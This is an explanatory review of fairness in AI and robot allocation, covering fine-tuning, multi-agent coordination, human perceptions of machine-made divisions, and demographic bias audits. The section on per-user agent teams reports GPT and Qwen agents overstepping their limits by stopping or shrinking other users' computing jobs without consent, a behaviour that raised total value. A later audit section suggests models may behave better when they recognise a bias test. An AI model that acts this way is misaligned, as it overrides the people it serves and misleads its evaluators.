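### Can human examples close the gap?

One possible remedy is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices between kidney patients, 30 made by each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more choices from each person. Accuracy rose by 15 to 19 percentage points, with the best model, Qwen-3-14B, going from 58 to 77 percent. They concluded that fine-tuning on a small number of examples is often effective.

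Han and colleagues were more pessimistic after fine-tuning Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B on people's judgments of their shares of treasure. Phi-4 got better at predicting whether people found a share acceptable, but mainly by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing good shares from bad ones. Gemma's accuracy on swaps fell by more than 40 percent. The researchers concluded that existing data sets on fair division are too small to teach a model to do more than imitate.

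Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The kidney study had more data than the treasure study, which had only 1,500 judgments spread over five versions of the question. The kidney task was also simpler. Each patient had three features, and most people's choices followed a pattern that a model could learn quickly, such as favouring younger patients. A decision tree trained only on the same choices reached 78 percent, slightly better than any of the language models. In the treasure task, a model may have to compare a share with a quarter of the total value or with three other pirates' shares, depending on the version of the question.

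A gain in accuracy does not show that a model has learned how opinions are spread. If 70 percent of people accept a certain share, a model that always answers "yes" matches 70 percent of them, while one that reproduces this split by answering "yes" at random 70 percent of the time matches only 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The kidney study shows signs of the same problem. After fine-tuning with a coin toss as an option, the models began to use it, but more than 60 percent of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which a person had tossed the coin. The models had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not which cases leave them undecided. Showing a model a few of one person's choices also did not enable it to predict that person's preferences. The two studies therefore differ mainly on whether predicting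 the usual answer is enough, rather than on what fine-tuning does.

A better test would compare the model's probability for each answer with the percentage of people who gave it, separately for easy and controversial cases. It would also need many people to judge each case, which the treasure data rarely provide because their 1,500 judgments are spread over 372 questions.

Another approach, suggested by Cookson and colleagues, is to have the language model only prepare the problem and let a conventional algorithm make the division. In the storeroom, a model could collect the workers' preferences and infer that a second torch is worth little to someone who already has one. A separate program could then maximize Nash welfare. The workers would know which rule decides the outcome, but they would still have to check that the model had recorded their preferences correctly.

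### One agent for each person

If every worker had her own agent, the division would result from what all the agents asked for, did and failed to do, and no single model would decide it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each agent served one user. It used up to five recent models: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 terra, and Qwen3.8-max.

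In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, patients with urgent problems called a fully booked clinic. The results below are for teams whose agents could send each other messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs:

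| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, groups arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

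Greed explains only part of this. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. When teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. No agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed to the order before the message had entered its working text.

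GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually achieved more total value than runs of the same scenario without them, so an owner who measured only the total would reward this behaviour. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly across users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. Another model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.

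Each failure needed a different remedy. In the computing setting, adding an agent that led the team and ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not teams of 16. At the clinic, firmer instructions to book patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, also above the coordinator's. For group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the team had ignored the request. Opus 5 honoured it in 46 percent of reruns with no changes, and in 73 percent when the platform blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

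The study compared two ways of using models but did not include teams of people, who also ignore messages and wait for someone else to act, so it cannot show whether models share worse than people do. A single coordinator is also a third party, so a worker who disagrees with its priorities has no agent of her own to argue for her. These scores do not measure that drawback.

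## Do people accept divisions made by a machine?

In a Turing test like the one in Montpellier, the judges don't know whether a person or a machine made a decision. Storeroom workers would know that a robot had chosen who climbs the ladder, and that alone could change how they see the choice. Experiments suggest that people rate a division slightly lower when it comes from a machine. Yet most of them would rather have an algorithm than a stranger divide their money.

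### The same split from a person and from a model

Niszczota and Antoniou ran two experiments with a total of 2,658 people, who predicted one another's ratings as in Krupka and Weber's method. In the first, a dictator game with British participants, 576 people rated a person's splits and 577 rated a language model's. In the second, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Both players were human in one version, and a language model replaced either the proposer or the responder in the others.

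The table shows how the average rating changed when a model took a person's place, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Amount given or offered, out of 10 | Model makes the split | Person rejects a model's offer | Model rejects a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
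| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

In the first two columns, the changes of 0.10 or more are statistically significant. Nothing in the last column is.

The largest drop, 0.21, is modest. Neighbouring ratings are 0.67 apart, so the average would fall by this much if about three in ten respondents lowered their rating by one step. Even the equal split's rating fell almost as much, though it remained the highest. The number of people who thought giving away all 10 pounds was the most appropriate choice was nearly twice as high for a model as for a person.

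People found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer when a model had made it, but this was not true of low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a model offering 8 out of 10 seems unfair to the person it represents, much like the agent that gave away half of a worker's bonus without asking her. But rejecting the offer would not protect that person, who would lose the remaining 2 as well. Some respondents may instead have thought the offer was a mistake that the responder should not exploit.

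The last column suggests that people accept a model as an enforcer that turns down bad offers on someone's behalf. The researchers chose the sample size to detect fairly small differences, but they could have missed even smaller ones.

People may not do what they call appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment in which people rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from an AI rather than a person. But in a well-known 2003 experiment, people minded low offers less when they came from a computer. Computers were much simpler then, and people may now attribute more intention to a machine or to whoever is using it.

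### Choosing the algorithm, then rating it lower

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants choosing who would divide their earnings picked an algorithm over a person 64 percent of the time. The study recruited 212 people in Hamburg, nearly all students, and 20 of them served as the human decision makers. The other 192 earned tokens from a coin toss (luck), from counting zeros (effort) and from a reasoning puzzle (talent), and then formed pairs. For each kind of token, the decision maker could leave the pair's earnings alone, split them equally or give them all to one player. Participants saw what each player had earned and chose either a person or the algorithm to decide. They did this six times with different partners.

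Fear of a biased human does not explain this preference for the algorithm. In one version of the experiment, everyone, including the decision maker, could see which of two paintings the others liked. Sharing even a trivial taste like this can lead people to favour their own group. Participants chose the algorithm about equally often whether the human might favour them, might favour their partner or had no reason to favour either. They did notice the risk of bias, because revealing the painting choices lowered their later ratings of the decisions by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

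Allowing for differences in the divisions themselves, Chugunova and Luhan found that participants rated a person's decisions 0.24 points fairer than an algorithm's and were 0.25 points more satisfied with them. The ratings did not depend on whether participants got the decision maker they had chosen.

The algorithm's own weakness was that it could mix conflicting views of fairness in one decision. It relied on a survey of 506 people and reproduced their disagreements at random. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76 percent of respondents left the earnings alone and 22 percent split them equally, so the algorithm chose those options with those probabilities. But it made a separate random draw for each kind of token. If half of the respondents would equalize everything and the other half would change nothing, separate draws for luck and effort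 would mix the two views half the time, even though each respondent is consistent.

In the experiment, 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions followed no single fairness principle, compared with 3 percent of people's. Participants rated such decisions 1.38 points less fair, whether a person or the algorithm made them. This was a larger drop than the 0.90 points for losing tokens overall. Participants were much more tolerant of decisions that followed one principle consistently, even if they would have used a different one.

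Chugunova and Luhan expect a more consistent algorithm to overcome the drop in satisfaction. Judging by their figures, it would probably help only partly. Each inconsistent decision lowers the fairness rating by 1.38 points, so ten more in every hundred lower the average by about 0.14 points. The human advantage of 0.24 points comes on top of that, because the statistical model already accounts for inconsistency. That advantage is uncertain, since it shrank to 0.12 points and was no longer significant when the researchers added participants who had been given no choice of decision maker and used a different statistical model.

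The algorithm could easily reduce the inconsistency by picking one survey respondent at random and applying all of that person's answers. It would then mix principles only as often as the respondents did.

### How both results can hold

When participants in Hamburg chose who would decide, they could compare only the two procedures, an algorithm based on the views of several hundred people and a single stranger whom the researchers had asked to be fair. Many people might reasonably prefer the algorithm without especially liking machines. When participants later rated particular results, the procedure's reputation seems to have mattered little.

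Both studies found that people rated the same division slightly lower when a machine made it, by up to 10 percent of the scale's length in the British experiment and about 4 percent in Hamburg. The machines also had different roles. The algorithm was a third party with no stake in the division, while the language model acted for someone who would profit from a low offer, so a stingy split could look like a way for that person to avoid blame.

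In a 2022 version of their paper, Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment by Bai and colleagues in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Those who got their lists from the computer considered them fairer and worked almost 20 percent more efficiently. But collecting items is routine, and workers might react differently if the computer also decided who got a bonus or faced a danger.

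### How judgments change while a robot works

Each of these ratings concerned a single decision. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues (2026) followed people's opinions of a robot as it made a series of decisions. Forty people played three two-minute rounds of a game based on Space Invaders, each trying to outscore a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, helped both players by shooting enemies on their sides of the screen.

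In the first round, Nao changed sides after every ten enemies. In each of the other two, it favoured one player for a minute and supported both equally for the other minute. It favoured the participant in half of the sessions and Shutter in the rest. After each round, participants watched a video of it and rated how fair Nao's support toward them had been up to three different moments, from 1 to 5:

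| Nao's support | Start | Middle | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased in the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 2.34 |
| Biased in the second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 | 2.63 |

Under equal support, ratings stayed stable and averaged 3.35. After an early bias, ratings regained only 0.30 of the 0.96 points they had lost, and this recovery was not statistically significant. Participants were rating the whole round so far, so they had good reason to keep counting the unfair minute. The round with the late bias also contained an unfair minute but ended with a lower rating, so recent treatment may weigh more than earlier treatment.

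Participants whom Nao favoured did not rate it significantly fairer than those it neglected did. This might be because the other player was a robot, or because groups of 20 are too small to reveal a moderate difference. The equal round always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the later drop.

The second study put two people side by side. Each of its 72 participants needed 1,350 points for a 2-dollar bonus, and Shutter was now the helper. Under the two unbiased policies, it either switched sides every 15 seconds or helped whoever was at least 50 points behind. Under the biased policies, it spent 50 seconds of every minute helping a favourite. Shutter explained its policy in advance and gave a reason each time it moved. Despite these explanations, people rated the biased policies lower, at 2.87 on average compared with 3.71 for the unbiased ones.

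Before the joint game, each participant had practised with Shutter under one of these policies and then predicted what it would do next. These predictions mattered once the players learned who had won a bonus:

| Participant expected | Shutter was unbiased | Shutter was biased |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased policy | 3.85 | 2.11 |
| A biased policy | 3.43 | 2.66 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The results are weak evidence that a robot should lower people's expectations, because participants formed their own expectations. Only 6 percent of those who had practised with a robot that favoured them expected the favouritism to continue, so the people who expected bias may have been unusual in other ways. Ratings of biased support fell from 3.17 to 2.38 in the last minute, when the players learned about the bonus, so some of the anger was probably about money.

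### Estimating a partner's sense of fairness

Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, propose a way to estimate from a robot's actions how fair people think it is, because the robot can't keep stopping to ask them. They assume that a person watches whom the robot helps and infers a weight α, which is how much the robot values helping that person rather than the other player. An α of 0.5 means that it values both equally. After each action, the person finds a weight more likely if a robot with that weight would have been more likely to take that action.

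If μ is the average of the weights the person considers possible and c is their confidence, from 0 to 1, then perceived fairness is

f = (1 − c) × 0.5 + c × g(μ)

The function g equals 1 when μ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as μ approaches 0 or 1. At the start, confidence c is low and the score f is close to a neutral 0.5. Once c reaches 0.8, a robot that has helped both players equally scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90. A robot that has favoured one player so heavily that g is 0.1 scores 0.18.

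In simulations, this model reproduced the main trends in Nao's ratings, including the weak recovery after an early bias. Ahmad and Fukuchi attribute the weak recovery to how surprising a streak is. If the robot tossed a coin each time, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of helping the other player eight times in a row, but a 70 in 256 chance of helping each player four times. The streak is therefore much stronger evidence about the robot's values than an even split, and a few equal turns afterwards are not enough to reverse the impression.

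The researchers compared only the general shape of the simulated and earlier results, and did not test the model on new people. The model counts how often the robot helps each player but ignores changes in the robot's behaviour over time. It would therefore give rounds with equally long early and late biases about the same final score, whereas people gave them 2.22 and 1.82 respectively. Because the model treats equal concern as the only fair policy, it would also lower a robot's score for giving Ben extra help because he had a back injury, even if Ana thought he should have it.

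### Sharing work with a robot

The robot may also do part of the work itself, in which case it has to divide tasks between itself and a person. Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, propose three criteria:

- Equality of workload: both do the same number of tasks, whatever the tasks are.
- Equality of capability: both do the same number of tasks that they are good at.
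- Equality of task type: both do the same number of tasks of each type.

Suppose a robot and a worker have eight labels to check and eight boxes to lift. The robot is better at checking, and the worker is better at lifting. If the robot checks every label and the worker lifts every box, the division meets the first two criteria but not the third. If they each check four labels and lift four boxes, the division meets all three, but the work takes longer.

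Chang and colleagues had 30 people sort items into bins with a robot. The task combined maths problems, which suited the robot, with moving objects, which suited the person. When the robot also moved objects as fast as it could, people's fairness ratings rose by 27 percent. The researchers conclude that visible effort matters more than how the tasks are divided. However, the robot also took over some of the physical work by moving objects, so the ratings could reflect the new division as well as the effort.

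Participants had two ideas of fairness. Some thought that each partner should do what it does best, while others wanted both to do some of everything, regardless of ability. A worker with the second view could resent a robot that always leaves the lifting to her, even if the work gets done sooner that way.

### Explanations, objections and a say in the result

People also judge the process an allocator uses to reach a division (procedural fairness), but a mathematical guarantee covers only the result. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) describes Spliddit, a website that uses fair division algorithms to split rent, taxi fares, chores and goods, and that advertised "indisputable fairness guarantees". In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) found that 30 percent of participants considered such an algorithm's division less than fair to themselves,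 and 36 percent less than fair to their group, although the algorithms had proven fairness properties.

One reason was that the algorithms left out some of people's ideas about fairness and their concern for one another. Ana might value the radio more than Ben does but want him to have it because he has been ill. If she enters her true values, an algorithm may well give it to her. People also made mistakes when expressing their preferences as numbers. In a second experiment, Lee and Baykal found that people considered algorithmic divisions less fair than those their groups reached by discussion, though this depended on their power in the group and their knowledge of programming.

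Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested ways to make an algorithm's divisions seem fairer with 71 people in 23 groups, who divided goods using Spliddit. Explaining the algorithm's fairness criterion did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing how everyone's preferences had led to the result had mixed effects, since an explanation can also give people something to object to. The division did seem fairer when the group could adjust it together, partly because people tried alternatives and found that none would please everyone.

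A group that adjusts its own division can correct a particular mistake, such as giving Ana the radio. Choosing the decision maker is a different kind of control, and it did not affect ratings in Hamburg. A participant there could choose the algorithm but could not change its decisions.

People often cannot renegotiate a decision but could still challenge it. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) reports that explanations made people feel better informed, while the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both improved people's overall perception of fairness. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect, so a storeroom's owner should not expect a manager's signature on the robot's decisions to reassure workers who cannot object. The study also identified a conflict between considering personal circumstances and treating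 everyone consistently.

Giving one person control over a division can disadvantage another. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports on discussions with people involved in Kiva, a nonprofit through which the public funds small loans. They cared about having some control over the system's decisions, but worried that promoting some borrowers' loans might be unfair to the others. If the storeroom robot let each worker change the rota alone, the first to log in would get the best shifts. If it required both to agree, the more forceful worker might still get the shifts she wants.

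### Announcing, timing and correcting a division

The robot's designer should choose a rule and have the robot explain it before the first shift, using examples of what each worker can expect. The robot must then follow it consistently, because people in these experiments punished both inconsistency and broken expectations. If it splits one raffle prize between the workers and lets the winner keep the next, it needs to give a reason the workers can check. Announcing a bad rule will not make it acceptable, as Shutter's openly biased policies showed.

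Turns should be short. Nao gave "equal" support by helping one player at a time and switching after it had shot ten enemies. If the storeroom robot sent Ben up the ladder for a month and Ana for the next, Ben could spend weeks thinking that it was biased. Swapping them every day would share the risk just as evenly, and both workers would be able to see that. A robot that is still learning which worker is good at which task should be especially careful, because it will make many of its mistakes in the first few days. It could alternate the tasks until it has enough data, which would also let it observe both workers at each task.

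Returning to equal treatment after a mistake prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. When Nao stopped favouring one player, the other still had the disadvantage from the first minute. If Ben has climbed the ladder on three shifts that should have been Ana's, taking equal turns now leaves him with three extra climbs. The robot could give Ana the next three, but it would have to announce why, or she might reasonably think it was now biased against her. Neither of the Space Invaders studies tested whether such compensation restores people's opinion of a robot. A researcher could easily test this by comparing a round in which Nao makes up for its earlier bias with one in which it only returns to equal support.

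An agent that represents someone should check with its client before offering more than half, since people object to an agent that is too generous with someone else's money.

Workers also need to be able to object while the decision can still be changed. The robot can take back part of a bonus or add to it the following week, but it has to receive objections about who climbs the ladder before anyone goes up.

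## What happens when the data say that age or sex should count?

The Montpellier robot estimates the age and sex of the two people in front of it and uses those estimates to divide rewards, effort and risk between them. A storeroom robot built the same way might give Ben the heavier box because he is a man. Whether he has grounds to object depends on how his sex relates to the division of work.

Sometimes a trait matters in itself. If the law bars anyone under 18 from driving a forklift, the robot has to know how old the workers are. More often a trait is a proxy that carries information about another trait, as when the robot uses sex to guess who is stronger. A trait may also be irrelevant to the division, as Ben's sex is to whether he earned a bonus.

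Even an informative proxy can lead to many mistakes. Suppose 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women in a workforce can safely lift a certain box, and the robot has to choose between a man and a woman picked at random. In 100 such pairs, the typical numbers would be:

| Who can lift the box safely | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the man | 48 |
| Both | 32 |
| Only the woman | 8 |
| Neither | 12 |

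A robot that always chooses the man will choose someone who can't lift the box safely in 20 pairs, including 8 in which the woman could have done it. In another 32 pairs, the man does the work only because he is a man.

### How copying turns a tendency into a rule

Suppose that a man and a woman are equally strong, but people who divide the work give the heavier load to the man 60 percent of the time. A model that outputs the most likely choice will give it to him every time. Over 250 shifts, he would carry the heavier load 250 times under the model, compared with about 150 times if a different person decided each shift.

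A designer who looks for the most accurate model will tend to pick one that always predicts the more common choice, because it matches more of people's answers than a model that reproduces their split at random. The random model would preserve people's bias instead of amplifying it, but equally strong workers would still have no reason to accept a 60–40 split.

Language models can have the same effect. Dickerson and colleagues found that, when choosing between two kidney patients, models pick the one fewer people favor far less often than people do. A patient whom most people would pass over because of age might therefore have some chance with a human decision maker but almost none with a model.

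A model trained on professional decisions can pick up a bias too. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to copy how a hospital in Bordeaux triaged patients, or ranked them by urgency. They had a second model rewrite about 72,000 other records with the patient's sex changed. The female version of a case was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. With American records, the figure was 2.2 points.

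These effects are small. In Bordeaux, the average difference was about 0.01 points on a five-level scale, which the researchers consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient. The study can't show whether the model amplified the staff's bias or reproduced it, because the staff never saw two patients who differed only in sex.

The storeroom's owner should not rely on complaints to reveal such a bias. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) review experiments in which people were less outraged by discrimination when a machine was responsible than when a person was.

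### Equal averages and the swap test

One way to look for bias is to compare the average shares of different groups, a criterion called demographic parity. For heavy boxes, it requires

average number per woman = average number per man

Another is the swap test, which changes a person's recorded trait, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the decision changes. If x stands for everything else the robot knows, the test requires

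decision(x, woman) = decision(x, man)

The flip rate is the percentage of cases in which the decision changes. The test is a practical approximation of counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person get the same decision they would have got if they had belonged to a different group. It is inexact because someone of the other sex might also have had a different height or work history.

A robot can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it measures who can lift the box in each of the 100 pairs and uses a trolley in the 12 pairs where neither can. It still needs a rule for the 32 pairs in which both can:

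| Choice when both can lift | Boxes carried by men | Boxes carried by women | Equal averages | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the man | 80 | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| Coin toss | 64 | 24 | Fails | Passes |
| Always the woman | 48 | 40 | Nearly passes | Fails |

Exactly equal averages of 44 boxes would require four women to lift boxes they cannot lift safely. The coin toss is easier to defend here because the remaining gap comes from measured ability rather than sex. If the robot were dividing bonuses between people who had done the same work, a gap of this size would be much harder to justify.

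People's views about group fairness also depend on what is at stake. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, people want similar admission rates across groups when an algorithm selects university students. For bail, they want the algorithm to wrongly classify people as dangerous at the same rate in each group. For loans, they prefer an algorithm that favours the applicants most likely to repay.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran the swap test on five language models, changing the patient's sex and first name in more than 9,000 records from a Boston emergency department. The models changed their urgency ratings in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of pairs. These rates don't show whether the changes disadvantaged one sex. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its changes went in both directions about equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the female version more than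 twice as often as to the male version.

DeepSeek-V3.1 did well on another criterion, calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same rate of some outcome, whatever their group. Its ratings predicted hospital admission about equally well for men and women. A hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the effect of the swap.

Some flips happen by chance. A second paper by the same researchers, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), cites a study in which six models changed their decisions in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of cases when given exactly the same prompt again. A tester has to measure this rate for each model. In the triage study it was 0.4 percent for Gemini-3-Flash, so chance explains very little of that model's 11.7 percent flip rate.

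The swap also has to be complete. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues changed the patient's sex only in the written notes, the model's scores tended to become more urgent whether the change was from woman to man or from man to woman. A tester who tried only one direction could have mistaken this for a bias toward one sex.

### The Moral Machine

The largest data set on whether age and sex should count comes from an online game about car crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a self-driving car that could not avoid killing one of two groups. Players saw 13 scenarios per session and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Most scenarios focused on the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status, species or number. The game also varied whether the car had to swerve,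 whether one group was inside it, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

Because so many factors changed at once, the researchers estimated each one's effect, averaged over the others. The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being saved was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. When one group is young and the other is old, this corresponds to saving the young about three times in four, so a car that followed the majority would always save the young.

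Players also tended to save women over men, fit people over large ones and executives over homeless people, but these preferences were weaker. Both men and women favoured saving women, but women did so more strongly.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young than the Western one. This preference was strongest in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and some countries with French influence. Preferences for high-status characters followed the same pattern, and the Southern cluster also strongly favoured women. Players in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. A designer who copied each country's preferences would therefore reproduce some of its inequalities.

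The players chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. They also had to choose one of the two groups every time, so a player who thought that sex should not count had no way to say so within a single scenario.

### An option to treat everyone equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain whom a self-driving car should save. Some had to pick one group, such as men or women, while others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved women. Among those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did. When the groups were children and elderly people, about 80 percent chose equal treatment.

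In another study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other's also depended on people's age, sex and status. Almost 90 percent chose the first car.

In a reply published with the article, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the answers. In the first two, the car would "kill" one group to save the other, while the third mentioned only treating their lives equally. The third answer could just as accurately have described the car as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6 percent still wanted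 the car to ignore sex.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Players who preferred equality could leave a slider in the middle or move it there. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most players still favoured the young. The sliders started at an estimate based on each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only sliders that players had moved.

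Both sides' data therefore suggest that most people don't want sex or social status to count, even though these traits influenced millions of their choices. The evidence on age depends on how researchers ask the question. If the storeroom's owner asks workers whether the man or the woman should carry the heavier box, she should also let them answer that sex should make no difference. Otherwise, her data could show a 60–40 preference that few workers would endorse.

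### What audits of language models find

Audits show that language models do not consistently favour the same groups that people do, even though many have learned from human text. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on yes-or-no decisions. Both were more likely to answer yes for women than for men, and for people aged 25 or 45 than for people aged 65.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide 10,000 dollars among people asking for help with rent, medical costs or education. Their names suggested their sex and ethnicity. When the requests were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally almost every time. When the requests also described different situations, equal splits became much rarer, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from 36 to 121 dollars. With four requests, 121 dollars is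 about 5 percent of an equal share.

Lukk suggests that models may recognize an obvious test for bias and behave better. But the 121 dollars averages the size of each model's gaps, regardless of which group gained, so random variation increases it. That variation is probably greater when the requests differ. The reason for a person's need had a much clearer effect. The models gave about 469 dollars more to people whose problems had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had made a risky choice.

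*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loans and emergency triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups or sexes showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The models always ranked applicants equally when only their ethnicity differed, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. Equal treatment of otherwise identical applicants is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding a bias, because the model may have no reason to prefer either one.

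In the same study, applicants listed first moved up by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings. A storeroom robot that consults a language model should therefore shuffle the workers' names each time. The results don't rule out every bias. For job applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but they couldn't do so for loans or triage.

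The pain study by Young and Matthews also found no clear demographic bias. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on patients who differed only in race and sex. In the larger part of the study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Yet the share of responses that gave the same white male patient a high dose of opioids ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's treatment far more than any demographic difference the study detected. The opioid results were less precise than the pain ratings, and the smaller part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

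The triage study's high flip rates seem to conflict with these results, but that study used different models and a different task. Bias may also depend on how clear a case is. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found bias by religious appearance, sex and race when the severity of an incident was ambiguous. The bias largely disappeared when the right priority was clear. The Bordeaux model's bias was also largest for cases of intermediate urgency. A designer should therefore test a robot on pairs of workers with nearly equal claims, where a small bias is most likely to decide the outcome.

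### When the robot misreads a person

In the Moral Machine, the car could always identify children and adults correctly. A real robot has to infer this from a camera image, and it may make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study of commercial programs that identified sex from photographs of faces. The error rate was below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

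If a robot with these error rates gave the lighter box to anyone it identified as a woman, a darker-skinned woman could get the heavier box by mistake about a third of the time. The rule about sex would then also discriminate by skin colour. High overall accuracy can hide the problem. If 5 of 100 workers are darker-skinned women and the error rate for everyone else is 1 percent, the program is still right about 97 percent of the time.

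The swap test cannot detect such errors when it changes only the sex recorded in the robot's data. The designer has to test the camera separately on people from different groups. Asking workers for their age and sex would avoid the errors, but a robot that needs to know who can lift a box can ask them that instead.

### Removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to hide the trait from the model. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on records that did not reveal the patient's sex, the gap disappeared. In *EQUITRIAGE*, hiding the patient's name, age and sex cut Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate from 11.7 to 0.5 percent, close to its noise floor, and barely reduced its agreement with human ratings. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced all five models' agreement with human ratings and increased the flip rate for four of them.

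These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because hiding a patient's sex makes the two versions of a case almost identical, so a model will pass the swap test nearly automatically. The model may still use proxies for sex that appear in both versions. A robot that gives heavy boxes to everyone taller than 175 centimetres would also pass, though most of the people carrying them would be men. Young and Matthews mention a widely used health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of their care as a proxy for illness.

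A better solution is to measure what the proxy stands for. The storeroom robot could ask each worker for the heaviest weight they are willing to lift, or offer a supervised test. This would correct its mistakes about strong women and weaker men. It would also protect a pregnant worker or one with a back injury, who could set a lower limit without giving a reason. Such limits can be abused, and a test lift takes time, but the robot makes far fewer guesses about people.

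If the designer still wants to learn from people's choices, she can penalize the model for treating groups differently. Suppose the model gives the heavier load to the man with probability p when both workers are equally strong, and training minimizes

error rate + λ × gap between men and women

where λ is the weight on fairness. If people chose the man 60 percent of the time, the error rate is 0.6 − 0.2p. For p of at least 0.5, the gap is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The model will always choose the man if λ is below 0.1 and choose each worker half the time if it is above 0.1, with nothing in between. The penalty reduces accuracy from 60 to 50 percent, but only at predicting choices that the designer considers biased. For workers who are not equally strong, the same penalty could push the robot to give someone a box they cannot lift.

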